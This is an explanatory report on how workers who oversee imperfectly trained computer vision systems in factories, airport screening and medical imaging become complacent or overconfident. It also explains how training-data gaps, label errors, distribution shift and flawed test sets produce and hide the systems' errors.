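# Complacency and overconfidence in workers who rely on imperfectly trained computer vision

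## Vision systems at work and the errors people must catch

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Workplaces usually use it for inspection, where software checks a photograph, X-ray image or video frame for a defect, weapon, tumour, face or hazard. Engineers once wrote the rules for such software by hand, specifying, for example, how far a component could sit from its proper place. A trained vision system has instead learned from example images to detect, classify or measure things in new ones. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" for such software because it describes a process rather than an impression.

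Few of these systems work alone. Factory inspectors, airport security officers, radiologists and drivers check the output, act on it or wait to take over, and their employers count on them to catch the software's errors. Complacency and overconfidence can both make workers miss those errors. A complacent worker checks the system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. An overconfident worker overestimates the system or his or her own ability to catch its errors.

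NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes a vision system in use at a GE Appliances plant in Georgia. When a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system halts that part of the line and plays loud music to summon staff. The company says a halted line costs $300 to $500 a minute, so a needless stop is expensive. If the cameras miss a wrong gasket, the oven may reach a customer.

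*SolderNet* (2022), a paper on inspecting solder joints, cites an estimate that human inspectors working without software err in 20–30% of cases. The rate varies widely with experience, fatigue and how often defects occur. This helps explain why firms buy vision systems, but it is also a reason to doubt that a person checking a system's output will catch every defect it misses.

### How a system learns to mark a defect

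Training begins with people labeling each image in a collection. For some jobs the label is a single word for the whole image, such as "defective" or "good". For others it is a box around the flaw or an outline traced to the pixel. Cox (2026), in *Computer Vision in Smart Manufacturing*, describes the matching outputs: a classification of the image, the location of a defect, and a segmentation of the abnormal area.

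The software is typically a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions, that takes in an image and returns a score. Before training, the scores are close to arbitrary. A training program runs the labelled images through the formula, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, images that resemble the labelled defects score high and images that resemble the labelled good parts score low, but the formula contains no separate description of what a crack is or why it matters.

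A formula with that many adjustable numbers can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples and test the finished system on those. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, did this for circuit boards. Their software used measurements that an inspection machine had taken from its images to predict which of the machine's reported solder faults were real. They randomly chose 80% of the earlier half of their records to build the software and kept the other 20% for the test.

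After training, someone has to choose a threshold, because the formula returns a score and the factory needs a yes or a no. The system marks an item (reports a target in it) when the score reaches the threshold and clears it otherwise. Raising the threshold stops fewer good parts but lets more defects pass, and lowering it does the opposite. If the scores of good and bad parts overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so the choice depends on how much harm each error does.

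Pfab and Rothering weighed both kinds of error when they set their target, which was for the software to dismiss at least 40% of the machine's false reports while letting through at most 1% of the real defects. They searched for the best threshold in five rounds on the building data and averaged the results. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that too many false rejects reduce production efficiency and operators' confidence, but that over-aggressive filtering may suppress genuine defects.

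### What the worker does with the output

Some workers see only the parts that the system flags. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a circuit-board line where one operator looks at each solder pin that the inspection machine flags and labels it good or bad. Another operator then inspects the pins labeled bad.

Automated detection now marks possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags, but airport security officers still search the images and make the decision, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019). They also have to search images with no marks. A driver whose car steers by camera instead has to watch the road and take over at short notice.

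These arrangements determine which errors a person can catch. For example, *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing*, a 2023 case study for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, describes a German plant that makes circuit breakers and industrial switching parts. The plant already had an automated optical test for faults at soldering points, but each false report required a worker to do a long check that demanded concentration. To reduce false reports, the company added trained software that uses X-ray images and earlier production data to calculate whether a reported fault is likely to be real. If it is, the plant sets the workpiece aside, and a worker at a separate station tests it and confirms or dismisses the finding. Nobody tests the workpiece by hand if the report is probably false.

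The worker can thus correct the software when it wrongly upholds a fault, but not when it wrongly dismisses one, because that workpiece never reaches the station. Staff told EU-OSHA that they spent less time at the screen, had more breaks and made fewer errors, and that the freed time went to other tasks. The study draws on at most five interviews and reports no error rates, so it is better evidence about how the work changed than about how many faults escape. *Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints* (2020) reports that a similar filter spared specialists from checking 66.5% of the normal joints in X-ray inspection.

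### Counting the errors

A hypothetical factory line produces 10,000 parts a shift, of which 100 are defective. The vision system marks 90 of the defective parts and 5% of the good ones as defective.

| Invented example, one shift | Defective parts | Good parts | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System marks | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| System clears | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

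The 10 defective parts the system clears are misses, and the 495 good parts it marks are false alarms. Both terms come from signal detection theory, a framework for analysing yes-or-no judgements, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) applies to airport screening. The hit rate is the share of targets that the system marks, here 90%. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, here 1%.

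A miscue occurs when the system marks the wrong spot in an image that has a real target elsewhere. If the software circles a harmless scratch on a part with a crack at the other end, the table still counts it as a hit. A worker who examines the scratch and finds nothing wrong may release the part. For simplicity, the example assumes that all 90 correct marks are on the defect.

Positive predictive value is the share of marks that are correct. On this line it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. People easily confuse it with the false-alarm rate, which sounds far more reassuring: the system wrongly marks only 5% of good parts, yet 85% of its marks are wrong, because good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. In general,

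positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ [(hit rate × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))]

which here gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. If one part in ten were defective, the same system at the same threshold would be right in two marks out of three. Real lines can be much worse than the invented one. In the circuit-board records that Pfab and Rothering used, about 99% of the faults that the inspection machine reported were false.

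Experience on the invented line encourages an inspector to dismiss the system's marks and to skip the parts it clears. Of every 13 marks, 11 are on good parts, so after a few hours an inspector has reason to expect the next mark to be wrong too and to pass the part after a glance. Of the 9,415 cleared parts, only 10 are defective, about 1 in 940. At ten seconds a part, an inspector would spend more than two and a half hours per defect found, and checking all the cleared parts would take 26 hours.

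The two shortcuts let through different numbers of defective parts. An inspector who examines every mark properly but never opens a cleared part lets 10 defective parts leave the factory each shift. If the same inspector also dismisses one correct mark in five, another 18 leave, which is more than the system missed. Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. If engineers lower it until the system marks 97 of the defective parts and 12% of the good ones, the number of marks rises to 1,285. Only 1 in 13 of those marks is correct, and only 1 cleared part in about 2,900 is defective. The system misses fewer defects, but both shortcuts look more reasonable.

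Psychologists use "compliance" for acting when the system gives an alert and "reliance" for holding back when it gives none. In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value alone, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of clearances that are correct. That share is 99.9% on the invented line, so an inspector who followed these two values would comply little and rely heavily.

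People may not judge a system's alarms and clearances separately. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds after a red or green cue. The reliability of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped using the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. False alarms may therefore also make people trust a system's clearances less, which would lead an inspector to search more.

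The experiment differs from factory inspection, though. Half of its images contained the target, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a factory, 1 part in 100 has a defect, and the inspector gets no feedback on a cleared part that nobody opens.

### Complacency, bias, trust and overconfidence

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), find broad agreement that complacency involves a person monitoring an automated system less often than some proper rate, with performance suffering as a result. Suppose the rules on the invented line tell the inspector to reopen every twentieth cleared part. This check finds one defect every two shifts on average, so an inspector who skips it on busy afternoons is complacent. If missed defects did so little harm that the check wasn't worth the time, skipping it would not be complacent.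 The proper rate is hard to set. Some researchers infer complacency only after someone has overlooked a failure, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because the outcome then helps to define its own cause. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argue that complacency occurs when manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one.

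Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by overlooking what the system did not report. It can affect workers even when they check the output. For example, an inspector might open a cleared part, see a line that looks like a crack, and still pass the part because the screen shows green.

Complacent or overconfident workers may over-rely on a vision system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is about language models, but it draws on older automation research that defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision one should have kept. An inspector over-relies on a vision system, for example, by shipping a cracked part because the system cleared it.

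Trust is an attitude, and workers do not always act in line with it. An inspector may say in a survey that the system is dependable and still reopen every twentieth part. A colleague who distrusts the system may reopen none because 585 marks take up the whole shift. Merritt and colleagues likewise observe that workload can pull attention away from monitoring even where trust is low.

Worker overconfidence is a mistaken belief about performance. For example, an inspector is overconfident in a system if they think it catches 99 of every 100 defects when it catches 90. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right. If it assigns 99% confidence to 1,000 clearances and 40 are wrong, it is right 96% of the time and is overconfident, whether or not anyone reads the confidence figure. Calibration is the agreement between stated or believed reliability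 and actual reliability, in both people and software.

Workers can also err by relying too little on a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this to workers who overrate their own ability or lose faith in a machine after seeing it fail, and who then ignore advice that would have helped. In the digit experiment, students were scored on how well they told targets from non-targets, with zero meaning guessing. In the conditions with the most dependable cues, they scored 2.05 and 2.39 in the two rounds with cues, but would have scored 3.03 by simply obeying the cues.

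On the hypothetical line, an inspector can make both errors in one shift, ignoring marks that should be checked and accepting clearances that should be doubted. Telling the inspector to trust the system less might lead them to recheck a few of the 10 defective parts it missed, but also to let through more of the 90 it marked correctly.

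## How faults in training data become errors on site

A trained vision system does best on images that resemble its training examples, so its errors cluster on particular materials, products, people or places. The 10 of 100 defective parts that the system misses each shift on the invented line are therefore probably not a random sample. Gaps and mistakes in the training images of targets mostly cause misses, while those in the images of harmless items mostly cause false alarms. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 sources of bias in medical imaging software, many of which have counterparts in factories and airports.

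### Missing and rare cases

A well-run factory makes few defective parts, so it has few pictures of them. For example, in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate artificial images of print defects on Philips shavers. They had 50 real images to work from, and only 10 of those showed smudged print.

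Training does not raise the score of a defect that looks unlike every defect in the training images, so the score can easily fall below the threshold. Training sets often lack types of defect that occur on site. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent public datasets for factory inspection contain four or five types of defect, while a real line may have more than 20.

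Training data for baggage screening has a similar gap. Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, compared 11 earlier X-ray datasets and found that nine contained no explosives. The largest of the 11 has more than a million images but only six classes of object. More images of those six classes would not help a system recognise a bomb inside a laptop. Suppliers of baggage software need hundreds or thousands of images for each category, according to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten suppliers by a security research centre. They need more if the items vary a lot or look like harmless ones.

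Some factories have too few images of defects, so they train the system only on good parts and have it mark whatever looks different. Such a system can catch kinds of defects that nobody has photographed, but its training images have to cover all the harmless ways good parts vary. If none of them shows a harmless film of oil, the system may mark every oily part.

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight methods of this type on images of a product with more than 20 kinds of real defect. With the threshold set to let 2% of defective parts through, no method cleared more than 28% of the good parts. On the invented line, that would mean more than 7,100 false alarms a shift. False alarms are this frequent because catching subtle defects requires a low threshold, and ordinary variation among good parts then exceeds it.

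### Wrong and inconsistent labels

If a labeller overlooks a crack, the training program treats the cracked area as good and lowers the defect score of anything that looks like it. The finished system then misses similar cracks. Marking harmless scratches as defects causes false alarms.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used collections of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object. In one collection, COCO, they found 16,219 objects without a box, equal to 44% of the original number of boxes. Only 254 boxes had the wrong name.

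Part of that 44% comes from a difference in convention, because the original labellers sometimes drew one box around a group of objects. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which their labellers largely agreed, the figure fell to 7.3%. By that stricter count, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four collections. The overlooked objects were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together. If a factory's labellers overlook small cracks, its system will learn to pass parts that have them.

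Experiments disagree about how much label errors matter. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) reports that randomly making 5% of labels wrong lowered a defect detector's average precision by only 0.006. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more targets with fewer false alarms. *ISP-AD* (2025) found no significant effect from wrong labels among tens of thousands of supposedly fault-free image patches.

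But in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), which added errors to four sets of farm images, finding and correcting the errors raised accuracy by 6–8 percentage points when 5% of labels were wrong and by 10–12 points when 20% were. These studies used different software, images and kinds of error, so no single figure for how much a wrong label lowers accuracy would apply to another site.

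The pattern of the errors probably matters more than their number. Suppose labellers on the invented line miss 1 defect in 20 at random. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 for every kind of defect. Now suppose instead that hairline cracks make up 5% of defects and the labellers miss all of them. The share of wrong labels is the same, but the system learns to pass every hairline crack.

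Labellers can also copy errors from suggested labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that people who saw a proposed category tended to confirm it, though the effect varied by dataset and was weak or absent in one. A firm that lets software propose labels to save time may therefore carry that software's mistakes into the new system.

Some labels record a past decision instead of what the system should detect. Drukker and colleagues give the example of software that predicts which patients need intensive care and learns from records of who was admitted. If a hospital admitted some groups less readily than others, the software learns to underestimate those groups' need for care.

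### Unrepresentative people and places

A system's overall miss rate depends on where it is used as well as on the software. If the targets fall into groups, the overall rate is

m = Σ w(k) · m(k)

where w(k) is the share of all targets that belong to group k, and m(k) is the share of that group's targets that the system misses. Suppose the system on the invented line misses 5% of defects on matte parts and 55% of defects on glossy parts, perhaps because the training images showed few glossy ones. At first, a tenth of the defects are on glossy parts. Then the factory takes on a new customer, and the share rises to four tenths.

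| Invented example, 100 defects a shift | Missed on matte parts | Missed on glossy parts | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 matte, 10 glossy | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 60 matte, 40 glossy | 3 | 22 | 25% |

The software has not changed, but it now misses two and a half times as many defects. The inspector would have trouble noticing, because if false alarms stay at 495, the system marks 570 parts a shift instead of 585, and 13% of its marks are correct instead of 15%.

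The best-known example of such a difference between groups comes from software that classifies faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points, so gaps of this kind can shrink quickly once someone measures them.

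Large differences between groups are not inevitable. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The evidence is weaker for small groups. The study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, but too few of them had cancer to rule out that the software had a lower detection rate than a human reader.

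Images can also fall into groups according to the equipment that took them. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, applying the same threshold to images from three makes of machine.

| Machine | Cancers | Cancers missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
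|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 7 | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| GE | 21 | 2 | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| Philips | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | 4.6% |
| All | 130 | 21 | 16.2% | 18.2% |

The Philips machines account for 27% of the cancers but 57% of the misses. On these figures, a clinic that used only Philips machines would have twice the miss rate of the programme as a whole. It would also see few false alarms, which might make the software look unusually good.

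The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 52%. Radiologists working without the software missed 2 of the 35, but the comparison favours them because most of the known cancers were ones they had found. An executive at the manufacturer said the company had trained the product on about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that a lack of Philips images caused the problem, but note that differences in image processing or quality could also explain it.

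### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that appears with the target in the training images but not in use. Suppose staff on the invented line photographed all the defective parts on a blue mat at the repair bench and all the good parts on the conveyor. The training program can then reduce error just as well by giving higher scores to blue mats as by giving higher scores to cracks. A system that relies on the mat misses cracks on the conveyor, where there is no mat, and marks good parts as defective if someone later lays a blue mat under the camera.

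Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, that their software could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital system than in those from another, so recognising the source helped to predict the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, the software did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data.

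Patient selection can create a shortcut even at a single hospital. Drukker and colleagues describe datasets that include patients who have both the target disease and a second illness but leave out patients who have only the second illness. In such a dataset, every patient with the second illness also has the target disease, so software can learn to detect the second illness instead.

*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in a standard collection of factory product photographs with random textures. Popular detection methods then performed 1.7 to 16 percentage points worse. The drop shows that backgrounds matter, but it doesn't prove that the methods had learned a shortcut, because a busy background also makes a defect harder to see.

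Software can also learn shortcuts from many images of the same few objects. Takele and colleagues raise this concern about earlier research on circuits hidden in laptops, which repeatedly scanned a small number of devices. Software trained on those scans can learn to recognise the particular laptops. For their own dataset, Takele and colleagues put all scans of any one device and its hiding place into either the training images or the test images.

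### Artificial images

Developers often fill gaps in their training images with artificial ones. For baggage screening, they may paste the X-ray of a knife into the X-ray of a harmless bag. For factory inspection, they may use rule-based software to draw defects or train an image generator on real defects. Some of the suppliers CASRA surveyed had trained only on real X-rays, while others had also used artificial ones.

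If artificial defects are sharper, larger or more alike than real ones, the system learns to find the artificial kind and misses real defects that look different. If they resemble dirt or glare, it marks dirty parts as defective. Generated images also have the same gaps as the examples used to train the generator. A generator trained on 10 smudges can produce 500 pictures of smudges, but they may all be variations on those 10.

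Sapoutzoglou and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 to 15 real images of each type of shaver defect and added artificial ones to bring the total to 50, 100 or 500 per type. The better of their two methods identified the correct type in 67%, 75% and 83% of cases, respectively. The test used only 24 real images, so the improvement from 67% to 83% is four more correct answers. All 24 showed defects, so the test could not reveal whether the artificial images led the classifier to mistake good parts for bad.

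In other studies, results vary with the kind of artificial image. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025), a study of surface inspection, compared training on real images, artificial images, and artificial images with water stains. The system found the smallest share of defects after training on the images with water stains. *ISP-AD* combined artificial defects with a small number of real ones and reports that this mixture met the requirements of industrial inspection.

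Generated images can also help a system perform better at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, covers software that looks for multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. On scans from outside its training source, the software had an AUROC of 0.836 when trained without an image generator and 0.933 when trained with one. AUROC is the probability that software gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

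### New cameras, lighting and sites

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it processes in use. It can later affect even a system with good training data, when a factory replaces a camera or a lamp ages. A shift causes misses if it lowers the scores the system gives to targets, and false alarms if it raises the scores of harmless items.

Kelly and colleagues saw the second effect when they ran Google's software in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023. They had chosen the threshold using images from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the software flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it ranked the women just as well as before but scored them higher overall. After the researchers raised the threshold, the software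 flagged 6.7% and 10% of women.

Adjusting the threshold works less well when a shift in the data also disrupts the software's ranking of cases. Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold from 23 to 16 for the Philips machines in the Swiss study, but the software still missed 8 of the 35 cancers.

X-ray scanners at security checkpoints differ in specification and wear, which changes the colour, depth and texture of their images, as *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (2025) explains. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, trained detectors on images from one scanner and tested them on images from another, covering all six train-and-test pairings of three scanners. A basic detector averaged 40 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A version that had also trained on unlabelled images from the second scanner averaged 56.

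The gain was uneven, with the score for knives rising from 17 to 41 and the score for umbrellas falling from 85 to 77. Heidari and colleagues do not report how the detectors did on the scanner that supplied their training images, so the 40 does not show how much the change of scanner lowered the scores. The improved version also used better training methods, which may account for some of its lead.

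Another comparison suggests that switching scanners has a large effect. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) tested ten detectors on six baggage datasets. The detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.65 on the dataset with a change of scanner and between 0.71 and 0.93 on the other five, although the datasets also differ in their bags and items.

*CRaFT-XDet* (2026) reports smaller losses of 5.4 and 12.2 percentage points when its detector ran on two unfamiliar datasets without further training. Under a stricter measure, which requires each box to fit the item closely, the detector's score fell from 0.80 to between 0.42 and 0.50. The detector still found most items but drew less accurate boxes around them. An officer who searches only inside the box could overlook part of the item.

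In factories, the effect of lighting depends heavily on the detection method. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a defect detector on products photographed under several kinds of light. Underexposed images lowered the AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points and the score for locating defects by 3.1 and 4.7 points. Overexposed images changed the AUROC little. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that another method's location score fell by 51.1% when test images from the same collection mixed several kinds of light.

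*ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested how well inspection software copes with unfamiliar conditions. The organisers gave teams 1,492 training images of semiconductor wafers and tested their systems on 2,323 others with different lighting, wafer textures and defect sizes. One score, for how well each system separated defective wafer images from good ones, ranged from 0.26 to a perfect 1.00 across 14 teams. The organisers identified false alarms as the main bottleneck.

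The team with the lowest score on this measure had the highest score for locating defects. A system can outline real flaws accurately and still be poor at identifying which images contain a flaw. The competition did not test the systems under the original conditions, so it cannot show how much each system's performance dropped.

Construction sites combine several of these shifts. Cameras that check for helmets and vests become less accurate when the light changes, something blocks the view or workers stand close together, according to *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026). In *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025), the main barriers to using such systems include differences between sites and the cost of retraining for each one.

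Medical software often loses less accuracy on new data than the Swiss figures suggest. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a system that tells COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans had an AUROC of 0.91 on its home data and 0.90 elsewhere. But a small change in a summary score can hide a shift between missed cases and false alarms. The system's hit rate fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 12.8% to 8.8%.

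Larger losses are also common. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of studies that tested medical software on outside data. Most of the models did worse on that data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many developers never run such a test. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included one.

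### When more images help

More training images help most when they come from the group in which the system fails. Suppose the factory collects more matte images for the hypothetical line where 40% of defects are on glossy parts, and this halves the miss rate on matte parts to 2.5%. The overall miss rate falls only from 25% to 23.5%. Halving the miss rate on glossy parts instead would reduce the overall rate to 14%.

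A large number of training images can therefore be misleading. The Swiss mammography product performed poorly on Philips machines even though it was trained on 6 million images. New images have the same gaps as the old ones if they come from the same cameras or the same careless labellers. The gaps may grow if the system selects which images are saved for retraining. For example, a factory that saves only images of the parts its system flags never collects the defects the system misses.

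The extra images do not always need labels. Heidari and colleagues' improved detector used unlabelled images from the new scanner, and a security checkpoint produces such images all day. A site still needs labelled images to check whether the adjustment worked, and it can use them in an acceptance test before relying on the system.

### Targets the system was not asked to find

A trained detector usually reports only the kinds of target on its list. Nearly all the baggage systems in CASRA's survey could detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, but only some could detect power banks or hand grenades. Airports use separate systems that recognise explosives by their material. When a baggage system clears a bag, it has found nothing on its list, so the officer needs to know what the list includes to judge how far to rely on the clearance.

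Factories face the same problem with missing or wrongly assembled components. Baitieva and colleagues note that most new methods look for structural damage such as cracks and pits. A missing screw leaves no such damage, so the software has to detect that an expected part is absent. If the hypothetical system had learned only from images of cracks, it would clear a product with a missing screw.

General-purpose AI models aren't limited to describing a fixed list of things, but a narrow instruction can make them leave things out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models almost always included the dangerous finding when instructed to report all significant findings, but included it in only 8% to 53% of cases when instructed to provide a detailed work-up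 of the nodule.

Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and told the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but nearly always mentioned it when told to describe everything. These were constructed cases, and the effect varied widely across the seven models in the full study; one largely avoided it. In a trial on 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate model review each case with an open-ended instruction, and this second model reported every finding the first had omitted.

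## Why test scores and confidence values can hide those errors

Buyers usually judge a vision system by its score on a set of test images, and many systems also attach a confidence value to each verdict. Both numbers can be high even when the system misses a whole type of defect. The test images may not include the cases the system gets wrong, and the network calculates its confidence from the same learned scores that produced the wrong verdict.

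### Tests with the same gaps as the training images

Developers often pick the test images at random from the same collection that supplies the training images. If that collection contains no glossy parts, the test won't either, so the score doesn't measure how well the system handles them. Even a test with the right mix of parts goes out of date when the mix changes. On the invented line, a test from before the new customer arrived would correctly give a miss rate of 10%, but the rate in the factory would then rise to 25%.

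A random split also inflates the score if the collection contains several photographs of the same object. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and medical waste in Bangladesh. Their random split put photographs of 155 of the 172 objects in both the training and the test images. They compared the results with those from a test in which every object was new to the software. The scores below account for both missed items and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

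| Software | Random split | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L, first trained on general photographs | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained only on the waste images | 98.2 | 79.5 |
| Small custom network, trained only on the waste images | 96.9 | 81.4 |

The two versions of MobileNetV3-L scored almost equally well on the random split, but they were 18 points apart on new objects. The two networks trained only on waste images missed 11–13% of the medical items, which a sorting plant would treat as household rubbish. Even the better software was 15 to 22 points less accurate on another team's photographs from Dhaka than on new objects from the same area, and no model recognised any of the mango peels.

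Developers call this kind of overlap data leakage. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) describes it as widespread and counts near-identical images as well as exact copies. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one developer recalled pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them at random. One warning sign mentioned in the interviews was an unexpectedly high score in situations where the team had little data.

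*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends keeping whole sites or devices out of training if the software will have to work at new sites or on new devices. It also warns against reusing a test set. If developers keep adjusting the software after seeing its test score, the score rises without a matching improvement on new images.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A test counts a verdict as right if it matches the label, so mistakes shared by the system and the labels inflate the score. Suppose 5 of the 100 defects on the example line are hairline cracks, and the labellers marked all five as good. The system misses those five and five other defects. In the test results, the system has flagged 90 of 95 defects, a miss rate of about 5%, when the real rate is 10%.

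In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used software to flag suspicious labels and had five people check each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet estimate rose to nearly 20% after experts also checked a sample of the labels that the software had not flagged.

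Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers on the full test set. But on the images whose labels needed correcting, the network that ranked first against the old labels fell to 29th, and the one that ranked last rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more readily than smaller ones. A factory that tests products against many wrong labels could therefore buy the one that best reproduces the labelling errors.

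Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same ImageNet test images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The estimates differ partly because Northcutt and colleagues also counted images that a second label fitted equally well. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, so wrong labels can also make a system look worse than it is.

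Wrong labels also make it harder to learn from a system's failures. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those that could be judged, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. An engineer who studies a system's worst failures should therefore check the labels before concluding that the images are hard.

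Missing labels can change a detector's score much more. When Penquitt and colleagues tested a detector on their fuller labels for a set of street scenes, its score fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Another detector, which had not trained on those scenes, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The fall overstates the labellers' mistakes, because the new labels include objects in areas deliberately excluded from the original test. The detectors' ranking stayed much the same on most datasets. But in *RePOPE* (2025), which corrected a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, some of the best-ranked vision-language models dropped to the bottom.

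### Accuracy when targets are rare

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. On the invented line, a system that clears every part gives the right verdict on 9,900 of 10,000 parts, so it is 99% accurate but finds no defects. The line's actual system gives the right verdict on 9,495 parts, or 95%, so by accuracy alone the factory would do better to clear every part without checking it.

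Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the hit rate and the share of good parts that the system clears. The actual system then scores 92.5% and the useless one 50%. But a single average still doesn't show which errors a system makes. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on drone photographs of power-line equipment. The models had no special training for the task and could answer "normal", "defective" or "cannot judge".

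| Model | Balanced accuracy | Defects called normal | Normal items called defective | Defects left unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.0% | 0% | 70.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8% | 8.9% | 31.8% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6% | 63.3% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3% | 39.8% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

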